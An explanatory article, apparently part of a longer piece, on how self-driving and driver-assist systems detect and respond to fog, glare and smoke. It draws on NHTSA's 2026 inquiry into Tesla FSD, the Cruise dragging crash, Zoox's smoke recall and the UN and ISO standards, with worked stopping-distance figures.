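The most useful question in the inquiry is how long each stage of the system's response takes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when it alerts the driver, and how much time passes between that alert and disengagement. It also asks whether the car brakes or steers before it hands over.

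Tesla's figures are not public, so the times in this table are assumptions, chosen to represent fairly quick software and a driver who had been looking away. The distances are for a car travelling at 70 miles per hour (113 kilometres per hour), which covers 31 metres every second.

| Stage | Time | Distance at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Fog is in view, but the software has not recognised it | 1 s | 31 m |
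| The software has recognised the fog, but has not alerted the driver | 0.5 s | 16 m |
| The driver looks up, understands the problem and begins to brake | 2.5 s | 78 m |
| The car brakes to a stop at 7 metres per second squared | 4.5 s | 70 m |
| Total | 8.5 s | 195 m |

In the lightest fog of the driving dataset described earlier, visibility was about 165 metres. If these stages began only when a stalled car came into view, the driver could not stop in time. The fog is visible well before the stalled car, so an alert that sounds as the driver enters the fog, with the stalled car still 400 metres ahead, leaves plenty of room to stop. A useful degradation warning therefore has to respond to the loss of visibility, before an object appears or the software loses track of one.

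Suppose an attentive driver at 70 miles per hour starts braking 1.5 seconds after an alert. If the alert comes one second before the car would reach an obstacle, the driver hits it at full speed. With two seconds' notice the impact is at about 62 miles per hour, and with three seconds' at about 40. With four, the car stops about 8 metres short. NHTSA's phrase "immediately before the crash" gives no exact figure, but an alert that late has very little value at motorway speed.

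Slowing down early is another way to gain time. If the software takes one second to raise the alert and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, a car with 100 metres of visibility can travel at up to 53 miles per hour and still stop within that distance. With 50 metres of visibility, the highest safe speed falls to 32 miles per hour.

The form of the alert can also slow the driver's response. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested their effect on drivers. Quieter alerts make some sense if many of them are false, but a driver watching the road may not notice a silent message on a screen, and one looking at a phone probably won't.

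### Misses, false alarms and untested conditions

A system can also err by reacting to things that aren't there. On the same day as the letter, NHTSA closed another inquiry into 695,000 Teslas that had slowed down unexpectedly. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency cited the low demonstrated hazard. Tesla still has a commercial reason to reduce such braking, because it annoys drivers, but the easiest way is to make the software less sensitive. The letter asks for every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether each one altered the rate of missed detections.

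NHTSA also asks for the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the degradation software, along with the threshold each one used. The agency could use these to calculate each version's detection power. It also asks how many of each version's training and test examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. If very few did, training on more of them might help, but if many did and the software still missed these conditions, the cause might lie in the cameras.

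Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras, and has asked for all related messages and test records. Despite the suggestive title, it is too early to treat the document as an admission, because the letter doesn't describe its contents.

The agency also asks which kinds of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise. Tesla can list only the conditions in which it has tested the software and seen it fail. A car may also give no warning in a condition that nobody has thought to test, so a complete answer would include the range of conditions tested as well as the known failures.

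### Tesla's side

Tesla disputes that glare and fog are a serious weakness. When an analyst asked about them on an investor call in April 2025, Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera", according to Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He said that a normal camera processes photon counts into an image, and that this processing washes out the picture when the camera points at the sun. He said Tesla's software skips that step and works directly from the counts. He added that the cars could see in fog slightly better than the average person.

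The argument about glare is plausible. Processing can discard information that the sensor captured, as happened with the lidar returns in dense fog, and software that receives the raw counts can use that information. But photon counting can't recover light from a stalled car if fog scattered that light before it reached the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether the car had this capability and whether it would have helped.

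Even if Musk is right about fog, a car that sees slightly better than a person still has to slow down in it. In Tesla's favor, a supervising driver can usually see the fog too. The company has also argued, in a separate investigation reported by Newsday, that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times.

This defence depends on drivers understanding what they are supervising. Someone can see fog without knowing how badly it affects the software. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. In its letter, NHTSA quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all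 conditions".

The engineering analysis was still open in August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the letter's 24 requests, including those about the nine crashes and the design of the alerts. The other answers, including those on the timing of each stage, were due on 12 August. Tesla's answers may not be made public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidential treatment for an entire earlier response, so no public version of it exists.

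### The Cruise crash

A supervised car can fall back on its driver, but a driverless car has to carry out its own fallback. On 2 October 2023, one of these fallbacks seriously injured a woman in San Francisco. She was crossing a street when a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, but it struck her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

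Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and published its report in January 2024. Exponent found that the car had detected and tracked the woman before the Nissan hit her, but that its information about her position became unreliable afterwards. The software registered the collision but placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it, so it classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact. If the software had classified the crash as a frontal collision, the car would have stayed where it was.

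The car had at least some of the information it needed to prevent the dragging. A wide-angle camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified them as part of a person or tracked them. As in the Uber crash in Tempe, the failure was mainly a misreading of data the car already had. The car finally stopped after it registered abnormal slip at one of its wheels, an indirect sign of the problem.

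Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under or beside the car, and the software had no reliable evidence of that. Suppose that one in 500 collisions the software classifies as side impacts leaves a person underneath. If dragging someone is a loss of 10,000 units and blocking the lane a loss of 2, pulling over has an expected loss of 20, so the car should stay still until someone has checked. Moving would be better only if the chance of a person being there were below 1 in 5,000.

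Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. The driver would not have needed to know what they had hit to decide to stay stopped. Cruise's software had to assign the collision to a category, and the rest of the system then treated that category as certain. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that the cars would stay stopped in similar cases.

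Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, later found a related weakness without a dragging incident. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how, in rare cases, a car that was stopped or barely moving could set off without continuing to detect a person lying right next to it. Zoox wrote that it expected no such risk at higher speeds because the software was very unlikely to lose track of a person while the car was moving. If a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and notify remote staff, who would look more closely.

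That separate system is a good safeguard because it can work when the main software is wrong about what happened. A car that kept track of hidden people would also keep treating the space beside it as occupied until it had evidence that the person had left.

### A robotaxi in smoke

Zoox issued another recall in July 2026, this time because of smoke. According to Quartz (2026), an empty Zoox car in Las Vegas encountered thick smoke on 20 June that hid an active fire scene nobody had yet closed off with traffic cones. The car braked sharply while trying to get clear, then stopped. A remote worker backed it out, and first responders put cones around the scene. Nobody was injured, and Zoox said it knew of no other similar event.

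Zoox's recall covers all 105 of its robotaxis on public roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations, particularly at active emergency scenes. The remedy is a software update, which Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* describes as adding smoke detection.

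Smoke hides what is behind it, as fog does, but heavy smoke also usually means that something is burning and that firefighters are there or on their way. A car that detects smoke should therefore lower its estimate of what its sensors can see and raise its estimate of the danger ahead. It may do best to stop before entering the smoke or take another route, since a car that stops inside it could block a fire engine. *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the top US auto-safety official had warned the week before the recall of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

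The two companies' cases are hard to compare directly because Zoox updated 105 cars that it operates itself, while Tesla has sold its software to the owners of millions of cars. But Zoox's recall updated its cars within a month of an event that hurt nobody, which shows that a regulator and a company can treat a failure to recognise poor visibility as a safety defect before it causes an injury.

### When stopping or calling for help is unsafe

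A car that stops in a live traffic lane because it is uncertain can cause a crash. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports on two fatal crashes in the United States in which Teslas were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the software stopped the cars, or whether poor visibility contributed. A driver who comes up behind at 70 miles per hour and takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 117 metres to stop. In dense fog, they may see the stationary car from only 50 metres away, and would then hit it at almost full speed.

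A car in fog can reduce this risk by slowing gradually, turning on its hazard lights and leaving the motorway at the next exit, provided it starts early enough. As in a handover to a driver, the safe options disappear as visibility falls. A car that detects the problem only when its cameras show almost nothing must either continue blind or stop in its lane.

Remote help can also fail when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis were designed to ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to cross a junction in a blackout. In a regulatory filing, Tesla (2026) cites Waymo's admission that it received more requests than its staff could handle. Replies were slow, and cars stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of junctions. Tesla competes with Waymo and had an interest in publicising this, but the account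 of the overload is Waymo's own.

Suppose 30 workers each take 30 seconds to handle a request from a car, so together they clear 60 a minute. They can handle a few hundred requests spread over a day, but if 600 cars ask at once, the last one waits ten minutes. Engineers who test each car alone would find that the fallback works. Fog could cause the same overload because it affects every car in a city on the same morning, so the company needs a plan for cars that get no reply.

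### What standards and rules require

The rules depend on who must act when the system can no longer drive safely. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into levels. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's FSD (Supervised), the driver must watch the road throughout and take over whenever necessary. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must respond to a request to take over. At Level 4, the system must reach a safe state by itself, within the conditions it was designed for.

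UN Regulation No. 157 applies to Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Countries in Europe and elsewhere use it, but the United States does not. The regulation requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to compensate for them, for example by slowing down, staying off or returning control to the driver. After signalling the driver to take over, the system must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which it brakes gently to a stop, but it may begin sooner if there is a severe fault.

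At the regulation's top speed of 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the usual limit for the manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres to stop. The ten seconds protect a driver who was reading or watching a film, but only if the car can still drive safely in the meantime. A car that suddenly enters fog with 50 metres of visibility can't drive safely at full speed, so it has to slow down while it waits for the driver.

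UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect in September 2024, requires Level 2 systems to check that the driver is paying attention, give increasingly strong warnings if they aren't, and respond if the driver stays unresponsive. Popa reports that the Dutch file on Tesla's system is sealed, so outsiders have trouble judging how well it meets these requirements in Europe.

The United States has no equivalent federal standard for detecting degraded sensors. Manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can act when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In Zoox's filing on smoke, the spaces for naming a federal standard that the cars had violated are blank. The agency could treat the problem as a defect without any rule about smoke. This approach is flexible, but it usually applies after something has gone wrong. Transport Topics reports that NHTSA aims to finalise broader competency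 standards for autonomous vehicles before President Trump's current term ends.

The ISO standard on intended functionality covers unknown dangers. A company can follow it voluntarily or because a customer or regulator expects it to. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. For known hazards, such as fog, developers have to identify what triggers the failure, improve the design and test the result. They also have to search for unknown hazards using methods such as road trials and simulation, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

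Cruise's crash shows how long that search can take. In its recall filing, the company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about three times that distance, or 30 million to 300 million miles, to have a 95% chance of at least one such collision. A simulator can cover the distance much faster, but it can reproduce the collision only if its designers have included a pedestrian whom another car throws into the robotaxi's path and a robotaxi that can lose track of her.
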